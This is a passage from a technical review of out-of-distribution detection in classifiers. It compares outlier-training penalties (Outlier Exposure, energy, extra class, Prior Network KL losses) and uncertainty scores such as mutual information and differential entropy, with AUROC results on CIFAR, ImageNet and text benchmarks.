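Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers for ten passes through the data with $\lambda = 0.5$, and scored each input by its highest class probability. They chose $\lambda$ using separate validation outliers, so the test outliers stayed unseen. The average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for a classifier of film reviews.

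### A penalty on the total

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that does depend on the total. The energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

If the concentrations are $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, their sum is the precision $S$, so the energy is $-\ln S$. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top class a probability of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which correspond to precisions of about 72,000 and 1,200.

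Cross-entropy doesn't fix this total, so Liu and colleagues add a penalty with two margins, $m_{\text{in}} < m_{\text{out}}$:

$$\lambda\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\left[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\right]\right\}$$

When an outlier's energy $E$ is below $m_{\text{out}}$, the gradient of the squared term with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $2(m_{\text{out}}-E)\,\hat p_k$. This is positive for every class, so training lowers all the logits, and the largest one most. The gradient shrinks as the energy rises toward $m_{\text{out}}$ and is zero once it gets there.

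The paper's training details list candidate values of −3 to −7 for $m_{\text{in}}$ and −15 to −27 for $m_{\text{out}}$. These ranges must be swapped, because with them neither the house number nor the photograph in the example would incur a penalty. With the ranges corrected, an outlier can have a precision of up to 148 without penalty if $m_{\text{out}}$ is −5. If $m_{\text{in}}$ is −23, an ID photograph needs a precision of nearly ten billion to avoid the penalty, which is far more than any count of training examples.

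The energy penalty doesn't constrain the class probabilities on outliers. A network can classify the lorry as a cat with near certainty and without penalty, provided that the total is low. Evidential networks avoid this problem because their evidence can't be negative. Each concentration is then at least one, so the precision can equal $K$ only if the Dirichlet is flat. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2021) rely on this property in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*. To reward vacuity directly, they subtract the average vacuity on outliers, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, from the evidential loss.

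The table compares the three penalties on the lorry, with all weights set to one and $m_{\text{out}} = -\ln 3$, the threshold at which the energy penalty for the flat Dirichlet reaches zero. The Outlier Exposure column shows how far that penalty is above its minimum.

| Output for the lorry | Outlier Exposure | Energy | One minus vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(101, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 12.5 | 0.97 |
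| Dir(34, 34, 34) | 0 | 12.4 | 0.97 |
| Dir(2.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 2.71 | 0 | not possible |
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vacuity penalty pushes evidence down most weakly on the outliers where the network is most overconfident, because its gradient with respect to the evidence is $K/S^2$. This gradient is about 1,200 times smaller at Dir(101, 1, 1) than at the flat Dirichlet.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same CIFAR-10 network with each penalty, and the average AUROC over six test sets was 98.9% with energy and 98.3% with Outlier Exposure. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 88.5% and 85.2%. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) refines the energy penalty by applying it more strongly to classes that are common among the outliers.

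### An extra class

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, label every outlier as class $K+1$ and train with standard cross-entropy. On an outlier, the gradient is $\hat p_k$ at each ordinary logit and $\hat p_{K+1}-1$ at the extra one, so training lowers the ordinary logits and raises the extra one. This constrains the total over the ordinary classes relative to the extra logit, but not its absolute size.

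Vacuity is a special case of this idea. An evidential classifier with evidence $e_k = e^{z_k}$ is equivalent to a classifier with an extra class whose logit is fixed at $\log K$. The extra class has probability $K/(K+\sum_k e_k)$, which is the vacuity.

One objection to an extra class is that it has a single weight vector in the final layer, so it may only recognise outliers that lie in that direction, while outliers can differ from the training data in many other ways. Thulasidasan and colleagues answer with experiments on networks trained on CIFAR-100. Their AUROC was 97.7% on LSUN's scenes, against a published 83.4% for Outlier Exposure. On house numbers, it was slightly lower than Outlier Exposure's, at 85.4% against 86.9%, and varied by several points between runs. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a reject class less competitive than Outlier Exposure, and *POEM* (2022) found it slightly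 worse than the energy loss when both used the same method of choosing outliers.

### What the penalties have in common

The methods in these comparisons differ in training as well as in loss. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) separates the two by working out what an ideal network would output under each loss. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ came from the ID data rather than the outliers, given how much each counts in the loss. Let $r_k(x)$ be the share of ID examples at $x$ with label $k$. The same analysis applies to the reverse KL loss of Malinin and Gales, whose optimal evidence for class $k$ is $\beta\, q\, r_k$.

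| Penalty | Ideal class probabilities | Where $q$ appears |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | $q\,r_k + (1-q)/K$ | Only in the class probabilities |
| Energy | $r_k$ | Energy falls from $m_{\text{out}}$ to $m_{\text{in}}$ as $q$ rises |
| Extra class | $r_k$ among the ordinary classes | The extra class has probability $1-q$ |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | $(1+\beta q r_k)/(K+\beta q)$ | Total evidence is $\beta q$ |

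Energy, the extra class's probability and a Prior Network's total evidence all rank inputs by $q$ alone. In the ideal case, each is equivalent to a two-class detector trained to distinguish ID data from the training outliers. Outlier Exposure's top class probability combines $q$ with the classifier's uncertainty about the class, so it also gives lower scores to ID photographs whose class is ambiguous.

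Bitterwolf and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the outliers. All methods used the same architecture and data, but the energy method fine-tuned a plain network with the outliers, while the others used them from the start. The table gives the false-positive rate, which is the percentage of OOD images that pass as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images.

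| Method and score | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, top probability | 53.0 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 80.6 |
| Outlier Exposure, top probability | 15.2 | 54.1 | 35.0 | 84.6 |
| Energy loss, energy | 18.6 | 65.6 | 35.9 | 92.8 |
| Extra class, its probability | 18.8 | 72.0 | 31.1 | 93.9 |
| Extra class, top ordinary probability | 16.5 | 55.2 | 33.3 | 84.5 |

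On average, all the methods trained on outliers are far better than the plain network and close to one another. They differ when the task is to distinguish one CIFAR dataset from the other, where the scores that depend on $q$ alone are worse than the plain network by as much as 13 points. CIFAR-100 photographs probably resemble CIFAR-10 photographs more than they resemble OpenImages ones, so a detector trained to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages often labels them as in-distribution. The top class probability does better because the classifier may still spread its probability over several classes.

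At the optimum, total evidence depends on unfamiliar inputs only through $q$, and therefore on the choice of training outliers. This is a concern for evidential methods because their supposed advantage is that they separate total evidence from class probabilities.

### Softer targets

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that equal class probabilities are the wrong target. A school bus is OOD for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it looks much more like a truck than a cat. In what they call over-softening, one gradient step towards an even split shrinks the gap between logits $z_i$ and $z_j$ by an amount proportional to $\hat p_i - \hat p_j$, regardless of how much the input really resembles either class.

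Their remedy is to use the network's own prediction as the target, softened by a temperature $T$ greater than one:

$$q_{T,k} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

One loss term pulls the network's output towards this target, and another pulls the target towards a uniform distribution. $T$ is learned along with the network's weights, and Outlier Exposure corresponds to an infinite $T$.

Suppose the logits for the bus are 0 for cat, 1 for dog and 4 for truck, which gives "truck" a probability of 94%. With $T = 2$, the target is 10% cat, 16% dog and 74% truck. Training on that target alone shrinks the gap between the truck and dog logits about a third as fast as training on an even split. It still eventually leads to an even split, because for any $T$ above one, a prediction equals its own softened version only if all the logits are equal. Softened targets therefore push predictions towards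 an even split less strongly, and the classification loss can offset more of that push. Like Outlier Exposure, they put no constraint on total evidence.

The theory behind the method is weaker than its results. Wan and colleagues define the margin as the average top probability on ID inputs minus the average on outliers. They derive an upper bound and conclude from it that too much softening reduces the margin. But an even split across the $K$ classes has a top probability of $1/K$, the lowest possible, so no other output on outliers can give a larger margin. The proof also substitutes a larger term where it needs a smaller one, and leaves the difference in a remainder that it doesn't bound. If softer targets help, that's presumably because of how they affect features that ID inputs share with outliers, such as the wheels of buses and trucks.

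The AUROC figures below are percentages for a small residual network. "Near" test sets contain objects similar to the training classes, and "far" ones contain things like digits, textures and scenes.

| Trained on | Near, Outlier Exposure | Near, AOE | Far, Outlier Exposure | Far, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 88.2 | 89.2 |

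Most of the gains are about one point. The largest is 4.6 points, on CIFAR-100's far test sets, and it shrinks to 0.8 with a wider network. Wan and colleagues also tried random soft targets, which are unrelated to what an outlier depicts, and reached 84.1% on the same test sets. More than half of the 4.6-point gain therefore doesn't depend on resemblances like the one between buses and trucks. On CIFAR-10's far test sets, random soft targets did slightly worse than Outlier Exposure, so resemblance may matter there.

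### Real outliers and noise

Any outlier penalty teaches the network to estimate $q$, which depends on the outliers as much as on the ID data. Using a real auxiliary dataset assumes that whatever separates the ID data from that varied dataset will also separate them from inputs in neither dataset.

Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing those that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. The creators of Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive images, so Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages instead. For text classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia.

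Their house-number classifier supports the assumption. After training on natural photographs as outliers, its AUROC on icons, including emojis, rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. The usual risk with a broad collection is that the network also becomes less confident on inputs it should recognise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that Outlier Exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes but made a CIFAR-10 classifier less accurate under covariate shift.

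Noise requires no data collection and covers every possible input, but it is a poor substitute for real out-of-distribution data. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an ideal detector trained against uniform noise ranks inputs only by the density of the in-distribution data, because the noise has the same density everywhere.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a density model on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihoods to detect images of house numbers. The model usually ranked house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 photographs, so its AUROC was only 15.8%. Fine-tuning on real outliers raised this to 75.8%. They also tried training a classifier with noisy copies of ID images as outliers, but it quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers.

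### Generated outliers

Generated outliers are meant to lie just outside the ID data. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2018), Kimin Lee and colleagues produce them with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. They also train the generator to make images for which the classifier's predictions are uncertain, and train the classifier to assign equal probability to every class for those images. In 2020, Sensoy and colleagues applied a similar idea to evidential classifiers, combining a GAN with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them.

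These methods assume that a network that is uncertain all around the edge of the ID data will stay uncertain further out. A few hundred points can surround a cluster in two dimensions, but a CIFAR photograph has 3,072 pixel values. Moving each one up or down gives $2^{3072}$ directions in which to leave the data, which is far too many to cover with training examples. Low confidence at the edge also doesn't guarantee low confidence further out. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that networks built from rectified linear units, a standard component, can be arbitrarily confident on OOD inputs.

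Hendrycks and colleagues tested Lee's method with a single network for all test sets. On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning that network on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, the GAN raised it from 67.2% to 69.3%, and fine-tuning raised it to 77.9%. Lee and colleagues had tuned a separate network for each test distribution using samples from it, so this comparison uses a weaker version of their method, but it is the relevant one when a network's future inputs are unknown.

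Hu and colleagues try to generate both close and distant outliers with one generator. They use a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator estimates how far the generated images are from the real ones. Early in training, the generator makes poor images that are far from the ID data, and later it makes closer ones. The evidential classifier trains on all of them in turn, while an extra term pushes the generator towards images with high vacuity. Training stops when the distance levels off, because the classifier might otherwise forget the distant outliers. They report a 7% improvement over the best competing method at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

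Other methods synthesise outliers in feature space instead of using images, by sampling unlikely points around the network's internal features for each class. This relies on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce unusual features. Tang and colleagues' evidential network assigned more evidence to abdominal CT scans than to blood cells, which suggests that the assumption can fail.

### Unlabelled data collected in use

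Perhaps the most direct source of OOD data is the stream of inputs that a deployed network receives. In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2022) train on this stream without labelling it. They assume that future unfamiliar inputs will resemble past ones, which is more plausible than assuming that they will resemble a public dataset. However, the stream also contains ID inputs, and nobody has labelled which inputs are OOD.

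In theory the mixture does no harm to the ranking. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the stream is OOD. Its density is then $(1-\pi)f_{\text{in}} + \pi f_{\text{out}}$, and a reverse KL Prior Network that treats the whole stream as outliers has an ideal total evidence of

$$\frac{\beta}{1+\gamma(1-\pi)+\gamma\pi\,f_{\text{out}}(x)/f_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

This falls as $f_{\text{out}}/f_{\text{in}}$ rises, so it ranks inputs in the same order as training on pure outliers would. The amount of evidence is lower, though. With $\beta = 100$, $\gamma = 1$ and a stream that is 10% OOD, even an unmistakable ID photograph should get only about 53 units instead of 100. Katz-Samuels and colleagues limit this kind of damage with constraints. Their method rejects as much of the stream as it can while keeping both the rejection rate for known ID data and the classification error below set levels.

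### Close outliers or varied ones

The argument for using outliers close to the ID data is that distant ones are too easy to detect. If every outlier differs from the ID data in some trivial way, a network can satisfy the penalty by detecting that difference. Hendrycks and colleagues saw signs of this with text, where detection improved significantly after they processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the ID text.

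POEM tests the choice of outliers separately from the choice of loss. It repeatedly samples a plausible boundary between in-distribution data and outliers, and trains on the outliers closest to it. Its false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.8%, compared with 7.2% for a method that uses the same extra-class loss but selects outliers by the network's confidence. Replacing the extra-class loss with the energy loss lowered POEM's rate on CIFAR-100 by a further 2.0 points.

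Outliers close to the training data cover only some of the ways an input can be unfamiliar, which is the argument for using varied ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult outliers, detection of the hardest anomalies improved but detection of noise got slightly worse. They also varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes used as outliers for a CIFAR-10 network and measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare the OOD inputs are. The area was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and adding more classes barely helped.

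The number of images matters less than their variety. Hendrycks and colleagues lost almost no performance when they used only 50,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. Wan and colleagues randomly discarded different shares of their outliers and found that using all of them wasn't always best.

The two aims conflicted on ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes. Wan and colleagues trained on it, using the other 800 classes of the standard ImageNet collection as outliers. Compared with a plain network, Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC on near test sets from 83.3% to 84.5% but lowered it on far ones from 90.1% to 88.2%. The OpenImages experiment had the opposite result for the CIFAR-100 network, which improved greatly on average but did worse against CIFAR-10. Both results fit Hu and colleagues' view that close and distant outliers are equally important.

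Similar limits appear with text. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) train a separate detector on the internal features of a frozen language model, so their experiments test the choice of outliers rather than a penalty on evidence. The detector works without outliers, but they also added up to 10,000 web pages as outliers for a model that summarises BBC news. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, this raised the AUROC from 97.5% to 99.9%, with larger gains as more outliers were added. On Reddit posts and casual dialogues, the AUROC was already above 99.7% without outliers, so it could hardly improve.

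For English-to-French translation, the outliers were 100,000 sentences from the web. The AUROC rose from 56.4% to 89.9% on a set of news sentences and from 78.5% to 98.0% on the Koran. It barely changed on medical text, and on legal text it fell from 63.2% to 60.3%, which is less than the variation between runs. Another detector trained with the same outliers reached only 30.1% on legal text, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Formal legal prose may look more like the translation model's training text than like web pages, in which case adding more web pages would not help.

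## Does the penalty separate ignorance from noise?

The penalty only partly separates ignorance from noise. On simple artificial data, training on outliers lets a network tell unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous familiar ones, as long as the uncertainty score suits the loss. With the wrong score, ambiguous inputs can score as more unfamiliar than the outliers. The separation is weaker on photographs. Networks trained on outliers still tend to give less evidence to familiar images that they misclassify, so low evidence alone doesn't show that an image is unfamiliar.

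### Three artificial clusters

In 2018 Malinin and Gales built two versions of a dataset with three classes, each a round cluster of points, with the centres equally far apart. The clusters have a standard deviation of 1 in the first version, where they don't overlap, and 4 in the second, where they overlap heavily. Malinin and Gales trained a small Prior Network on this data and mapped its entropy and differential entropy across the plane.

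When the clusters were separate, the maps of entropy and differential entropy looked alike, with low values on the data and high values elsewhere. Entropy is enough in that case, because few familiar inputs are ambiguous. When the clusters overlapped, entropy was high both in the overlap and far from the data, so high entropy could mean either an ambiguous input or an unfamiliar one. Differential entropy stayed low over all the training data and rose outside it.

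These maps left out mutual information, a measure of distributional uncertainty in the paper's own theory. In the 2019 maps, mutual information was highest on the class boundaries under forward KL and outside the data under reverse KL. Malinin and Gales also found that the forward KL network's expected data entropy was uniform inside the data, although the classes overlap much more in some places than in others.

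Under both losses, differential entropy was low inside the data and high outside it. It followed the overlap between classes more closely under reverse KL, and Malinin and Gales suggest that in this case it measures total uncertainty instead of lack of knowledge. In theory the difference is only one of degree, because at the minimum of either loss, an input that is equally likely to belong to any class still has much lower differential entropy than the flat Dirichlet.

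Mutual information can fail even on this simple problem when training includes no outliers. In *Beyond First-Order Uncertainty Estimation with Evidential Models for Open-World Recognition* (2021), Corbière, Lafon and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to three similar clusters using only the labelled points. Its mutual information fell with distance from the data, because a linear classifier's evidence keeps growing with distance from the class boundaries.

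In two dimensions, though, outliers can surround the data on every side. In a similar test, Nandy and colleagues used 600 outliers from the area around 600 labelled points. Such experiments show whether a loss produces the right outputs where outliers are plentiful, but not what happens where there are none.

### Noisy digits

Few images in MNIST or CIFAR-10 are ambiguous, so Malinin and Gales made digits harder to read by adding random noise during both training and testing. The pixel values ran from −1 to 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 3, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The networks then had to tell MNIST digits from Omniglot characters. The AUROC figures, in per cent, were:

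| Network and score | No noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| Prior Network, mutual information | 99.5 | 22.3 |
| Prior Network, differential entropy | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The 22.3% is worse than guessing, so the Prior Network's mutual information was usually higher for noisy digits than for Omniglot characters. Monte Carlo dropout did far better on the same score without training on outliers.

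Malinin and Gales trained the Prior Network with the forward KL loss, which probably explains both of its results. The loss can go wrong even when noise leaves a digit readable. In the case of three classes again, with a target of Dir(101, 1, 1) for a cat, if 80% of a certain kind of photograph are labelled "cat", 10% "dog" and 10% "fox", the forward KL loss is lowest at about Dir(0.55, 0.20, 0.20).

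The mutual information of that output is about 0.51 nats, compared with 0.27 for the flat Dirichlet, so by this score the photograph looks less familiar than an outlier. The output's differential entropy is about −4.5, compared with −0.69 for the flat Dirichlet, so by this score the photograph looks familiar. The two scores disagree because the density is concentrated in the corners, as it was for Dir(0.22, 0.22, 0.22). Lists of probabilities drawn from different corners put most of the probability on different classes, which raises mutual information.

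So the 99.8% doesn't show that the network had plenty of evidence for noisy digits. It may well have had less evidence for them than for the outliers, in which case differential entropy ranked the two correctly for a reason other than the amount of evidence.

The same pattern can appear without added noise. When Nandy and colleagues trained a forward KL network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, its AUROC against TinyImageNet was 73.3% with mutual information and 93.7% with differential entropy. Against a set of textures, the figures were 68.2% and 98.6%. The gap depends on training details, since Malinin and Gales's own forward KL network reached 92.4% against TinyImageNet with mutual information.

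Anyone deploying such a network has to choose the score before seeing the unfamiliar inputs, and the score with the better theoretical justification would have been the wrong choice on the noisy digits.

### Equal precision, different shapes

Reverse KL is supposed to solve the problem by giving ambiguous and clear photographs the same precision, but Nandy and colleagues argue that it doesn't fully succeed. They split the loss into a term that always flattens the Dirichlet and a term that sharpens it with a strength set by the target evidence $\beta$. The loss assigns all of $\beta$ to one class for a clear photograph but divides it among the overlapping classes for an ambiguous one. The ambiguous photograph therefore gets a flatter Dirichlet, closer to what the network should output for outliers.

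Their example is a pair of Dirichlets with a precision of 102:

| | Dir(0.01, 0.01, 101.98) | Dir(34, 34, 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0008 | 0.0097 |
| Differential entropy (nats) | −199.1 | −3.45 |

Mutual information is twelve times higher for the ambiguous output, although both outputs have the same precision. However, this pair overstates the problem because it uses concentrations of 0.01, while the reverse KL loss has a target of one for every wrong class. Its target for a clear photograph, Dir(101, 1, 1), has almost the same mutual information as Dir(34, 34, 34), and both are far below the flat Dirichlet. With three classes, therefore, mutual information would easily separate ambiguous photographs from outliers in an ideal reverse KL network.

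Differential entropy leaves a smaller margin, and so does a larger number of classes. With 100 classes and $\beta = 100$, the precision is 200, and a photograph that could equally belong to any class gets a concentration of two for each. Its mutual information is 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the flat Dirichlet. But even the target for a perfectly clear photograph has a mutual information of 0.21 and a vacuity of 0.5. The main problem is then that $\beta$ is too small for so many classes, which brings all familiar photographs, clear or ambiguous, closer to the outliers.

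### Concentrations below one

Nandy and colleagues' remedy is to move the outliers further away. They train the class probabilities with cross-entropy and control the precision with a separate term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\ln\hat p_y-\frac{\lambda_{\text{in}}}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma(z_k)\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\left[-\frac1K\sum_{k}\ln\hat p_k-\frac{\lambda_{\text{out}}}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma(z_k)\right]$$

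Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function and each concentration is $e^{z_k}$. With both $\lambda$ weights at zero, this is Outlier Exposure. A positive $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ raises all the logits on familiar photographs, and a negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ lowers all the logits on outliers.

Rewarding precision directly would be simpler, but precision has no upper limit, so the logits would keep growing until the reward outweighed the classification loss. In practice, the training loss stopped being a valid number. The logistic function levels off in both directions, so its gradient shrinks once the logits reach about 5 for familiar photographs or −5 for outliers.

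With three classes, logits of −5 give concentrations of 0.0067 each and a mutual information of about 1.08 nats. That is four times the flat Dirichlet's 0.27 and close to the maximum of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. Nearly all of the density is in the corners of the simplex. Taken literally, this output for a lorry means the lorry is certainly a cat, certainly a dog or certainly a fox, with no indication of which.

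Such an output can't be interpreted as a count of evidence. A concentration of 0.0067 would require evidence of −0.993, and the vacuity would be 148 instead of at most one. Evidential networks usually can't output negative evidence, so this remedy isn't available to them.

It also changes which score works. The table below compares the ideal outputs under the two KL losses with outputs under the remedy, using logits of 5 and −5 for the remedy. A useful score must be higher for the outlier than for the ambiguous photograph, which could equally show any of the three classes.

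| Loss | Ambiguous photograph | Outlier | Mutual information, ambiguous / outlier | Differential entropy, ambiguous / outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Dir(0.22, 0.22, 0.22) | Dir(1, 1, 1) | 0.66 / 0.27 | −4.2 / −0.69 |
| Reverse KL | Dir(34, 34, 34) | Dir(1, 1, 1) | 0.010 / 0.27 | −3.45 / −0.69 |
| Separate precision term | Dir(148, 148, 148) | Dir(0.0067, 0.0067, 0.0067) | 0.002 / 1.08 | −4.9 / −284 |

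Mutual information fails under forward KL, while differential entropy fails under the remedy. Total entropy is 1.10 in every case, so it can't distinguish them. The experimental results match the last row. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with the remedy and tested against TinyImageNet, the AUROC was 99.0% with mutual information and 6.0% with differential entropy.

Nandy and colleagues also tried keeping the reverse KL loss and lowering the target concentration on outliers to 0.1 for every class. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on TinyImageNet, this reduced the AUROC from 83.8% to 80.4%. The loss is lowest at the target, but the trained networks often output concentrations both above and below one for outliers.

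### Detection results

The comparison used CIFAR-100 as outliers for the CIFAR-10 networks and CIFAR-10 as outliers for the CIFAR-100 networks. AUROC is given as a percentage. The score is the top class probability for Outlier Exposure and mutual information for the other methods.

| Trained on | Test images | Outlier Exposure | Reverse KL | Positive $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ | Negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ |
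|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 89.5 | 83.8 | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 92.2 | 89.3 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 79.7 | 76.9 | 83.6 | 85.2 |

The remedy, in the last column, has the best figure in every row. The STL-10 row is harder to interpret because nine of that dataset's ten classes are also in CIFAR-10, so a higher figure there means the network rejects more pictures of cats, ships and lorries that it should recognise.

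Pushing concentrations below one accounts for less than half of the gain on CIFAR-100. A positive $\lambda_{\text{out}}$, which doesn't push them down, accounts for 8.4 of the 10.7 points gained over reverse KL on TinyImageNet. In a cleaner comparison, Nandy and colleagues kept $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ at 0.5 and set $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ to zero. This gave 93.6% on TinyImageNet and 95.9% on LSUN, and the negative weight added less than one point to each. Training the class probabilities and the precision separately seems to matter more, perhaps because reverse KL with $\beta$ near 100 leaves only a small gap between familiar photographs and outliers when there are 100 classes.

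Another of their experiments suggests that ambiguity between classes isn't the main obstacle. They trained a binary classifier to distinguish familiar photographs from outliers without using the class labels, so overlap between the classes couldn't confuse it. The CIFAR-10 version matched the remedy against TinyImageNet, at 99.0%. The CIFAR-100 version did much worse, scoring 84.8% against TinyImageNet and 65.4% against textures. If class overlap had been the limiting factor, ignoring the classes should have helped.

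### Evidence and mistakes

A more direct test of the separation is whether evidence predicts mistakes on familiar photographs, which it shouldn't if mistakes come from ambiguity and evidence reflects only familiarity. It did for the reverse KL networks described earlier. The table compares them with Nandy and colleagues' other networks, giving the AUROC, in per cent, for detecting misclassified photographs by their precision:

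| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential loss, no outliers | 76.7 | 43.4 | 72.7 |
| Reverse KL with outliers | 88.7 | 73.1 | 70.2 |
| Separate precision term, negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ | 89.9 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

The networks trained on outliers are mostly further from 50% than the one trained without them, and evidence depends more on difficulty with the remedy than with reverse KL. The 2018 results are consistent with this. The mutual information and entropy of Malinin and Gales's Prior Network detected misclassified CIFAR-10 photographs equally well, each with an AUROC of 92.1%.

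The remedy can still help if it moves outliers further from misclassified photographs. To measure this, Nandy and colleagues scored each image by its top class probability and differential entropy, fitted a Gaussian to each group of images, and computed the KL divergence between groups. For CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, the divergence between outliers and correctly classified photographs rose from 12.6 under reverse KL to 20.7 with the remedy, but the divergence between outliers and misclassified photographs rose only from 1.4 to 2.1.

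For CIFAR-100, the divergence between outliers and misclassified photographs rose from 1.8 to 44.5. The Gaussian fits probably make that gap look larger than it is, since an AUROC of 94.5% means the two groups still overlap somewhat. Even so, the improvement is far larger than on CIFAR-10.

Davies and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that training on outliers weakens the link between evidence and mistakes. Besides the weaker correlation across digit classes for Prior Networks, they found a correlation of −0.49 for the 2020 method of Sensoy and colleagues, which trains on generated outliers.

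They also tested how well simple classifiers could predict an input's true class from its uncertainty value alone. For networks trained without outliers to label film reviews as positive or negative, the classifiers predicted the label with 94.3% accuracy, about the same as the full network's 94.0%. On digits, their accuracy was 37.9%, compared with about 10% for guessing. If the uncertainty value measured only ignorance, it should be of little use for predicting whether a reviewer liked the film.

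With Prior Networks, accuracy fell close to chance. It was 55% on film reviews, with book reviews as the outliers, and 15.2% on digits, with handwritten letters as the outliers.

The two sets of results are compatible because Davies and colleagues compare whole classes, while Nandy and colleagues compare individual images. A Prior Network can give every class the same average evidence and still give less to the hard images within each class. The tasks also differ. Digits are rarely ambiguous, so a test on them can't show much about overlap between classes.

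An AUROC above 50% isn't necessarily a fault, either. A cat photographed from a strange angle is both hard to classify and unlike most of the training data, so a perfect measure of familiarity would also predict some mistakes. Separating the two explanations would require knowing which photographs are ambiguous, for instance from how often people disagree about them, but the photograph experiments have only one label per image.

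### One score for both problems

For many purposes it doesn't matter why a network is unsure. An operator who only has to decide whether a person should check a photograph wants to catch ambiguous and unfamiliar ones alike. Mutual information can miss the ambiguous ones, and entropy ignores the total amount of evidence. Corbière and colleagues therefore propose a score that responds to both. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class, the score is

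$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\beta^{(\hat y)})\right]$$

This score is the reverse KL loss for a labelled photograph, with the predicted class in place of the label. With the usual settings and three classes, the target when the prediction is "cat" is Dir(101, 1, 1). An output equal to the target scores 0, Dir(34, 34, 34) scores about 105, and Dir(1, 1, 1) scores about 141. An ambiguous photograph, with evidence split evenly between the classes, therefore scores lower than one for which the network has no evidence. The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is the same for both.

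Corbière and colleagues point out that the score also rises when the precision exceeds the target, which could reveal unfamiliar inputs that receive too much evidence. But the rise is small. Dir(1001, 1, 1), with ten times the intended evidence for "cat", scores less than 3. Tang and colleagues' evidential classifier assigned more evidence to CT scans than to the blood cells it was trained on. A network that behaved this way could therefore still give the CT scans a lower score than any ambiguous blood cell.

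They tested how well the score detects misclassified photographs and TinyImageNet images, in equal numbers, using CIFAR-10 networks trained without outliers. The AUROC was 83.4% for mutual information, 87.2% for entropy and 90.4% for the joint score. An existing method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of each class, reached 90.2%, so the joint score's advantage is mostly over scores computed from the Dirichlet.

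When the network picks the wrong class, the joint score compares the output with the wrong target and can be too low. Corbière and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network to predict the score computed with the true class, which raised the AUROC to 91.2%. On misclassified photographs alone, the joint score already reached 92.1%, compared with 84.1% for mutual information.

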